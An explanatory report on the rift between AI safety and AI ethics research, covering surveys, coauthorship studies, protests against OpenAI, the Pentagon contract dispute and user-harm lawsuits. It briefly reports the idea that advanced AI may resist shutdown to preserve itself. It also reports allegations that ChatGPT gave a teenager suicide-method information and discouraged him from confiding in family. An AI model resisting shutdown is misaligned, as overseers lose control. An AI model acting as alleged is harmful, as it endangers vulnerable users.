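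*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human-like, makes a similar distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but leaves open how warnings about the future affect funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The Zurich experiments can't show whether this is right, because their participants were reading five headlines, not setting policy agendas.

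### Laws, searches and grants

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who acknowledged being closer to the safety side looked for signs that the pause letter and the extinction statement had distracted from present harms in the months after they were published. No single piece of evidence was strong, but most of it supported the same conclusion.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that fear of extinction had not taken over policy. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a loss both for people concerned about present harms and for those concerned about future ones.

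The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That may have been true, but the number of sessions was limited, and the organizers gave most of them to the safety community's concerns.

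The evidence from Google searches was mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations and those for Emily Bender by 0.4, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. On Twitter, critics who focused on AI's present harms gained followers faster during the alarm about extinction, and the follower counts of Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each jumped suddenly.

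Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Over the same period, its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on these harms.

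These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support, but not a slower or smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, which could hide a small loss, and grants take months to decide, so a drop in funding could appear later. If interest in algorithmic bias doubled with the extinction warnings but would have tripled without them, the warnings would have slowed its growth even though every graph went up. The researcher tried to adjust for general interest in AI with a statistical model, but could not rule out other causes.

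Blaming the warnings is just as difficult when attention does go elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal claims. If investment in AI rises and present harms get worse, critics may say that talk of extinction made AI look powerful and attracted the money. But ChatGPT could have attracted the investment by itself, and the investment could then have made people more afraid of extinction, rather than the other way around.

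The same paper considers whether AI companies use warnings about extinction as a diversion. It grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms. But it argues that OpenAI's exit agreements are evidence against a deliberate diversion, because they discouraged former staff from criticizing the company about anything. If OpenAI had wanted the public to worry about superintelligence instead of underpaid data labelers, it would have had little reason to silence the people most worried about superintelligence. This is a good argument about the agreements, but OpenAI's lobbyists could still have used extinction to divert attention in other settings.

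Better evidence would come from the people who decide which projects to fund or which witnesses to hear. A foundation's records might show that its staff turned down a project on biased software to pay for one on superintelligence, and a legislative committee's papers might show which witnesses it dropped. Until someone collects such evidence, both sides are mostly guessing about how warnings affect institutions.

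### Who writes papers with whom

Even if the two concerns don't compete for readers' attention, the people who hold them might still work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this by looking at who writes papers together. They worked as follows:

1. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on AI and language technology, covering 2020 to 2025.
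2. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
4. They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as safety and only 0 counts as ethics, so this paper is "mixed".
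5. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper. This reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564.
6. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together.

About 45% of the papers were purely about safety and 46% purely about ethics, while under 10% mixed the two. Roytburg and Miller's main result concerns homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations take place within one community or the other.

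The overall figure is higher than both group figures because each link between the groups counts only once in the overall figure but is included in both groups' totals. Suppose there are 1,000 links, of which 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers, and 169 cross between the groups. Then 831 links, or 83.1%, stay inside a group. Safety researchers take part in 638 links (469 plus 169), and 73.5% of those stay inside their group. Ethics researchers take part in 531 (362 plus 169), and 68.2% of those stay inside theirs.

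#### The missing middle

These numbers are consistent only if everyone in the calculation belongs to one of two groups. But 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors.

The analysis can't simply have left out the mixed authors, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. Every paper in the collection has at least one keyword, and those keywords count toward the score of each of its authors. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would become mixed, so two pure authors from opposite sides can never have a link.

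So the links between the safety and ethics communities must involve authors with keywords from both, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to whichever side was closer. Someone whose keywords were 55% safety and 45% ethics would then count as a safety researcher, and their paper with a pure safety author would count as a collaboration within the safety community. On this reading, the 83.1% means that most collaborators lean the same way, but not that they work "exclusively" on one subject, as Roytburg and Miller claim they do. About half of the researchers who publish repeatedly in these fields have used the vocabulary of both.

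Some of that overlap may also be accidental. The safety keywords include ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could match them just by describing its data validation. Too many authors would then be classified as mixed.

A different flaw makes the divide look wider than it is. When five people write a paper about jailbreaks (ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules), all five receive that paper's score. They are then likely to be placed in the same group, so their links look like a preference for working within their own field, even if nobody chose coauthors that way. Labeling each pair of coauthors using only the papers they had not written together would be better.

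#### Comparing the network with chance

Roytburg and Miller checked their results against two kinds of randomized network. They made one by keeping the links between authors and shuffling the labels that marked each author as a safety or ethics researcher. They made the other by rewiring the links while keeping the number each author had.

The homophily result passed both tests easily. With groups of roughly these sizes, about half of all links would stay inside a group by chance, so 83.1% is much higher than expected. But shuffling the labels also removes the similarity that co-authors have from sharing a paper, so the test can't show how much of the difference comes from researchers avoiding the other field.

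The randomized networks cast more doubt on another of the paper's claims, that contact between the communities depends on a very small group. Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the bridging connections, but their detailed results count authors, not papers. They took the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of them. The figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels and 77.0% with rewired links. Almost any large network of co-authors has a few people with many contacts, and most short chains go through them.

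They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because it weakens when the best-connected authors are removed from the network. Removing 200 authors lowered the 88.1% to 50.8%. But it fell to 47.5% with shuffled labels and to 18.3% with rewired links, so the real network held up better than either randomized version. *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science doctoral students analyzed 200 safety papers, describes a similar dependence within AI safety on a few researchers with several affiliations.

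Part of the apparent gap between safety and ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's data comes from ethics researchers being thinly connected to one another. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is some evidence of separation. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure an ethics researcher is slightly closer to the safety community than to other ethics researchers.

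The two communities probably work apart to a considerable extent, since nine in ten papers use only one side's keywords. But the evidence is less precise than the study's figures suggest. The study also measures collaboration, not attention, and researchers can read and cite people they have never written with. Nor does it show why the communities work apart. Disagreement about extinction may produce this pattern, but so may a department that hires only computer scientists.

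### What AI researchers worry about

Both sides often quote surveys of AI researchers. The best-known one asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 about several possible outcomes. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey favored an alarmist view. People asked for the probability of extinction will usually give a number, even if they have never worried about it.

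*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, asked a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team invited 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and kept 4,260 responses. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

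The 3.4% figure spread quickly. Nature covered it in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), whose title misstates the result. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researchers' account for Responsible AI UK, answers "Our survey suggests not". But a question about someone's single greatest worry can't show what else worries them. A person who fears misinformation most and extinction second would not be in the 3.4%.

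The rest of the answers make this clearer. No worry was common:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Training data | 1.1% |

The 3.4% figure for extinction doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it, since bias got only 4.5% and nobody concludes that they hardly care about bias. O'Donovan and colleagues also coded "alignment and control" separately from extinction, though many safety researchers would consider them much the same concern. Together the two categories could cover up to 7.4% of answers, about as many as jobs.

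Asking researchers for their greatest worry can miss other concerns they hold. Only 1.1% named training data, but when the team asked about it directly, more than 65% wanted limits on the text and images that companies may use. A direct question about extinction might have produced a similar increase.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers should concentrate on the risks already worrying people instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey alone can't support that advice, because counting people's worries doesn't measure how large the dangers are. The results are also getting old, since the survey ran in June and July 2024, before AI agents were doing much of the work at leading laboratories. Only about 5% of the people they invited finished it.

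The survey's date makes it a useful test of the distraction argument. The researchers answered a year after the extinction statement and had probably heard more about existential risk than almost anyone. If such warnings easily drove out other concerns, the effect should have appeared in their answers. Most of them still named the misuse of AI, false information, lost jobs or another problem that did not involve an AI escaping control.

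A much smaller survey suggests why researchers disagree about the risk itself. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people could always switch off, and thought the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted AGI to be built more slowly.

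The groups disagreed less about what to do. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated them. Only 17% thought that safety work often slowed progress and wasted time.

Field found that the least worried people also tended to know least about the safety community's ideas. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea behind the example of a paper-clip machine that resists being switched off. (Field writes in his summary that only 21% had "heard of" it, but he used a stricter standard.) Among people familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% believed that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

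Field suggests that some people are skeptical because they don't know the research. The link could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. They were better informed and more worried than the rest, so they may account for some of the pattern. Field also had participants read a short article, usually a warning about advanced technology, and it hardly changed their views. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, reading should have reduced it more, though one short article is a weak test.

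### Where the two sides have worked together

In January 2025 a large international group published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI led by Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell contributed from the safety side. So did several people better known for work on present harms:

- Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and who complained in 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on;
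- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have spent years criticizing exaggerated claims about AI;
- Alondra Nelson, who led work on a proposed AI bill of rights in the Biden White House;
- Emma Strubell, whose estimate of carbon emissions Bender and Gebru used in "Stochastic Parrots".

Roytburg and Miller nevertheless cite the report as a product of the divide and write that it largely neglected bias and fairness. This is too harsh, because the report has a section on bias, though it gives more space to other risks. They also count the 2023 pause letter as common ground, which is too generous, because the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers publicly rejected it.

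The Future of Life Institute, which had organized that letter, tried again in October 2025 with a statement on superintelligence. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed. Most of the other famous signers were from outside both communities, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has written about the damage AI may do to wages, privacy and democracy, was among the signers closest to the present-harm critics. Gebru and Bender were not among the prominent signers.

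The statement met one of the critics' objections to the pause letter, because requiring public support would give people outside the technology industry a say. The organizers also mentioned lost livelihoods and civil liberties alongside extinction. But a ban on superintelligence would not help someone wrongly rejected for a job by an existing program, so a critic could support the statement and still think it would do little for the people they worked with.

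Researchers from the two fields now also share a conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second one, in 2026. They noted that even this association's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like some sessions to require papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields.

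They also suggest research that would need both kinds of expertise. Safety researchers have developed ways to look inside a model and find out what it is responding to, mostly hoping to catch deception. An auditor could use the same methods to check whether a hiring program was inferring applicants' sex from their hobbies. Another proposal is a shared test that a model would pass only if it resisted jailbreaks and treated different groups of people fairly. A company such as OpenAI could then no longer meet one community's standard while ignoring the other's.

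## Protests and boycotts against OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Safety researchers and critics of present harms rarely write papers together, but people with both kinds of worry have often protested together outside OpenAI. The first protesters there mostly feared human extinction. By 2026, climate activists, students worried about jobs, and ChatGPT users angry about a Pentagon contract had joined them. The contract also set off a large consumer boycott over surveillance and weapons, two issues that don't clearly belong to either side.

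### Who protests, and for what

Five groups have organized most of the protests against OpenAI:

| Group | Demand | Method | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, since 2023 | An international agreement to halt work on the most powerful AI | Lawful marches and lobbying | Volunteers, most of them worried about extinction |
| Stop AI, since 2024 | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI | Nonviolent lawbreaking, such as blocking doors | A small group based near San Francisco |
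| QuitGPT, since January 2026 | That users leave ChatGPT | A consumer boycott, and later a sit-in | Online supporters, led by young pro-democracy and climate activists |
| Stop the AI Race, marching since March 2026 | That each leading company promise to pause if all the others do | Lawful marches | Researchers, academics and safety advocates |
| Irreplaceable, since August 2026 | A freeze on AI development while Congress writes rules | Walkouts and rallies | Climate, civil rights and labor activists |

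PauseAI and Stop the AI Race both take seriously the argument that if OpenAI stopped alone, its rivals would carry on. PauseAI therefore wants governments to negotiate a halt that covers everyone. Stop the AI Race instead wants each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Sloan admired this demand, but would not have joined a march with the vague message that AI is bad.

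A chief executive would give up very little by making the promise, because no company would have to stop first. That makes a refusal hard to explain, but every company could also sign and keep training models for years while arguing over whether its competitors' promises were credible.

Stop AI would not be satisfied with a pause, because its members think AGI will probably cause human extinction whenever somebody builds it. QuitGPT has the least in common with the other groups because it recommends switching to other chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which does not help people who want Anthropic and Google to stop as well.

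### From small protests to a padlocked door

The early protests were tiny. In May 2023, a handful of people held up signs outside a talk by Sam Altman at University College London, asking OpenAI to give up on AGI. In February 2024, PauseAI and a smaller group protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, a month after the company removed a general ban on military uses from its policies. The protesters wanted OpenAI to refuse military customers and stop trying to build AGI, combining concerns about weapons and extinction two years before the Pentagon boycott.

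Stop AI was willing to break the law. On February 22, 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

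Police had arrested several Stop AI members since 2024, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that she planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. She cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The defense wanted Altman to testify, and in November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

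Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. The jury still found Kaufmyn guilty of all four misdemeanors, including trespassing and refusing to disperse, as Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported on June 10. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began her term on August 14 and was probably the first person to go to jail for a protest against AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

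The verdict doesn't settle whether AI is as dangerous as Kaufmyn thinks. A necessity defense generally requires showing that no lawful alternative would have worked and that the crime could reasonably be expected to prevent the harm. A juror could share all of Russell's fears and still doubt that padlocking one company's door would reduce the danger.

The blockade attracted limited publicity. About 20 people, most of them Stop AI members, came to the press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn has since said that the group is turning toward City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

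### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies, but none did so outside OpenAI. Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had fasted for two weeks in 2022 over climate change, and in June of that year he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the end of the constitutional right to abortion, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He gave Anthropic a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything he could to end the global race. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted him to explain face to face why he had the right to endanger society, according to California Insider's *Man goes on hunger strike in San Francisco*. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to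 shut down".

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They told Dazed that if the company's head says its technology might kill everyone, his actions should match his words. Several researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices stopped to talk to them. Protesters concerned with present harms had already gathered at Meta's offices to complain that the company had taken people's work to train AI.

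### A missing activist

A leader of Stop AI said that Sam Kirchner, one of the group's co-founders, had punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organization. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days. Other members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

No attack followed, and as of July 2026 Kirchner was still missing. At the group's press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch, saying that its members were worried about him. The episode damaged Stop AI's reputation, but its members had behaved responsibly by giving up whatever privacy the group had to protect the people they were protesting against.

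### The Pentagon agreement

The boycott grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had won a defense contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and wanted the contract to forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons that choose to strike without human oversight. The Pentagon would not accept those limits. In late February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline, and Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* reports that he objected because some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and others were beyond what the technology could safely do.

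On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The administration also said it would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had kept for foreign adversaries. Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The timing angered people as much as the agreement did. Earlier that week Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position, and many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing its refusal. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that people had chalked attacks on the deal on the sidewalks outside OpenAI's offices that weekend, and mostly praise outside Anthropic's.

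OpenAI said it had secured the same two limits by other means. The part of the contract it published allowed the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", but named the laws and policies that restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also build a separate program to check what military users typed and block requests that violated either limit, and it might train the models themselves to resist such requests.

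The contract's protections depended largely on whether the Pentagon could change the rules later. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that writing current law into the contract protected the company if the law changed. Charles Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was probably right about surveillance law but not about weapons, because the limits on weapons came partly from the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon can rewrite its policies at any time, and nothing in the published text required it to keep following the old one. Outsiders could not check the rest of the contract because OpenAI had not published it in full, saying that government rules barred it from doing so.

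Critics also asked about data that anyone can buy. An intelligence agency could buy location records from a phone app and running routes from a fitness app, then have an AI combine them to work out who attended a protest and where they live. The purchase may be legal, but the agency would be surveilling a large number of people without tapping any phones. Anthropic had reportedly been especially worried about this use of AI. Mulligan conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial data, though the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

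Leo Gao and Boaz Barak, who both work on alignment at OpenAI, disagreed about the deal. Gao publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing", while Barak defended the deal and thought Anthropic had expected too much from contract wording. Their disagreement was over surveillance and weapons, which have little to do with an AI escaping human control.

### Altman's defense and the amended terms

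In a question-and-answer session on Saturday night, Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had rushed it to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and he called the action against Anthropic "a very bad decision". He was also surprised that so many critics seemed to trust unelected technology executives more than a government that answers to voters.

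Altman's last point was a good one, since both safety advocates and present-harm critics had complained for years about executives making such decisions. But a company that refuses a sale does not overrule the government, which can buy from another company, as the Pentagon did that evening. A software engineer who protested outside OpenAI the next week made the same argument: "People have the right to say no to a contract."

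On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced that it had amended the contract. Altman said the new wording barred the intentional use of its systems to monitor Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and that agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use them without another change to the contract. This partly closed the gap that Mulligan had acknowledged two days earlier. But one protester told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing they had seen of the deal showed that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. By Thursday, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards.

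Amodei was harsher in a leaked message to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He apologized for the tone on Thursday and said the message did not reflect his considered views. He also headed a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his percentages are weak evidence. Anthropic did not oppose all military AI. Claude was already helping the armed forces analyze data for strikes on Iran, and Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that the model was not yet reliable enough.

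### How many people quit ChatGPT?

Organizers started QuitGPT about a month before OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, partly because Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee supporting President Trump. The Pentagon deal gave the campaign a much bigger audience. Within days the organizers claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, and about a week after the deal they claimed 2.5 million.

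Both numbers include more than canceled subscriptions. Farrant explains that the 1.5 million included people who had canceled, shared boycott messages on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. The 2.5 million combined cancellations, pledges to stop using the app and posts about the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT would count the same as someone who stopped paying $20 a month. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.3% of its users. The loss of income could have been proportionally larger if many of those who left were paying customers.

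App data are better evidence that some people acted. Live in the Future, using other people's figures, reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28, one-star reviews rose 775% and downloads fell 13%. Downloads of Claude rose 51% in a day, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, which Kahn also reported.

A 295% rise means almost four times as many removals as usual, but without the usual number nobody can tell how many people that was. If 10,000 people normally deleted the app in a day, 39,500 did so on February 28. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people probably reinstalled it later. A store ranking depends on new downloads, so it can change sharply while the number of regular users barely changes. The figures show a burst of anger over one weekend and some benefit to Anthropic, but they aren't enough to confirm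 that anywhere near 2.5 million people left.

Few of these people attended QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* counted about three dozen people, and Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* put the crowd at 40 to 50. The turnout suggests that few of those who shared a post were ready to do much more, although most of the campaign's supporters did not live near San Francisco and could join the boycott without attending a protest.

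### Surveillance, weapons and everything else

The protesters chanted against robot wars and an "AI surveillance state", but they came for many reasons. A man in a cardboard robot mask feared weapons that kill "with no conscience". A woman from a climate nonprofit hadn't followed the Pentagon dispute closely and was worried about data centers' use of water and electricity. A retired history teacher hated billionaires. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody" or take away everybody's power. Most of the people Platformer spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude.

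Krueger said he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer doubted that one existed yet, because the protesters had little in common beyond disliking OpenAI.

Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two issues that brought present-harm critics and the safety community together, are hard to assign to either side of the split. Present-harm critics have opposed automated surveillance for years, and it doesn't require superhuman AI. But a government that could watch everyone and never lose power would also meet the safety community's definition of an existential catastrophe. An autonomous weapon takes the decision to kill away from humans, which sounds like the safety community's central fear. But if it strikes exactly the people its commander wanted dead, the weapon is under control and the commander is at fault. Both groups would want to read the contract, though present-harm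 critics would ask who is on the target list and safety researchers would ask whether anyone can call the weapon back.

These uses also fall near the middle of most of the scales that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed, between a biased hiring tool and a rogue superintelligence. The technology largely exists, the harm could begin at once or grow over decades, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how likely the harm is. People who disagree about extinction could therefore share an objection to the deal.

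### The attack on Altman's home

A few weeks after the boycott, opponents of AI had to answer for an act of violence. According to the authorities, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home at about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where, the FBI alleges, he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he wanted "to burn it down and kill anyone inside" (complaint quoted in Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*). Nobody was hurt.

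Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas accused of a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO. Federal officials said he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document opposing AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had written about "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint (quoted in OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

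He also faces local charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July the court scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at Altman.

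Some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the violence. PauseAI and Stop AI reject violence, and Stop AI had gone to the police about Kirchner, one of its own founders. One defendant with a reported psychosis is weak evidence about a movement of thousands, and his writings don't weaken the case for AI risk. But activists have reason to think about how an unstable listener may take their words. At Stop AI's press conference before the trial, Krueger had said that AI companies "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for nonviolent action, but people usually think they are allowed to use force against someone holding a gun to their heads.

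### Wider protests in 2026

The marches aimed at the AI race grew during the year. On February 28, the day after the Pentagon deal, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led up to 500 people, by the organizers' count, past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wanted a global pause on AI and democratic control of it (Intelligibberish, *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows*, 2026). In March, nearly 200 people joined the first Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, which went from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (exchange4media, *Stop the AI Race*, 2026). On July 11, hundreds walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some under a giant PauseAI banner (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). These marchers treated OpenAI as one of several companies in the race, while QuitGPT had singled it out.

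Other protesters were more concerned with money and politics. On August 10, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, with signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". Police ended the sit-in after two hours and arrested 13 of the students for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). QuitGPT had organized the protest with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. One student organizer, who did not mention extinction or the Pentagon, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any power left in politics.

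That Friday, as Kaufmyn began her jail term, demonstrators near Seattle made fun of the fear of losing control of AI. They walked into the lobby of OpenAI's Bellevue office dressed as "AI agents" in hot pink vests, carrying balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

On October 20 Irreplaceable held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Some held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and an organizer from Stop the AI Race gave a speech. A freeze would serve both groups, since it would stop new data centers as well as more powerful models. They would probably disagree about when to end it, because Congress could pass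 laws on water, wages and elections within a year or two, but a safety researcher would want the freeze to last until somebody knew how to control a superintelligence.

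## Lawsuits over harm to users, and what polls say about OpenAI

By the end of 2026, bereaved families and nine American states had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed its users. Polls from that year show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but more of them trust OpenAI than distrust it, and more than two in five have no opinion of the company.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on August 26 they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

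Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege that it became his "confidant and therapist", gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him draft a farewell note. They say OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted. They argue that the company could have cut the conversations off, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. They also allege that OpenAI loosened its safeguards before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

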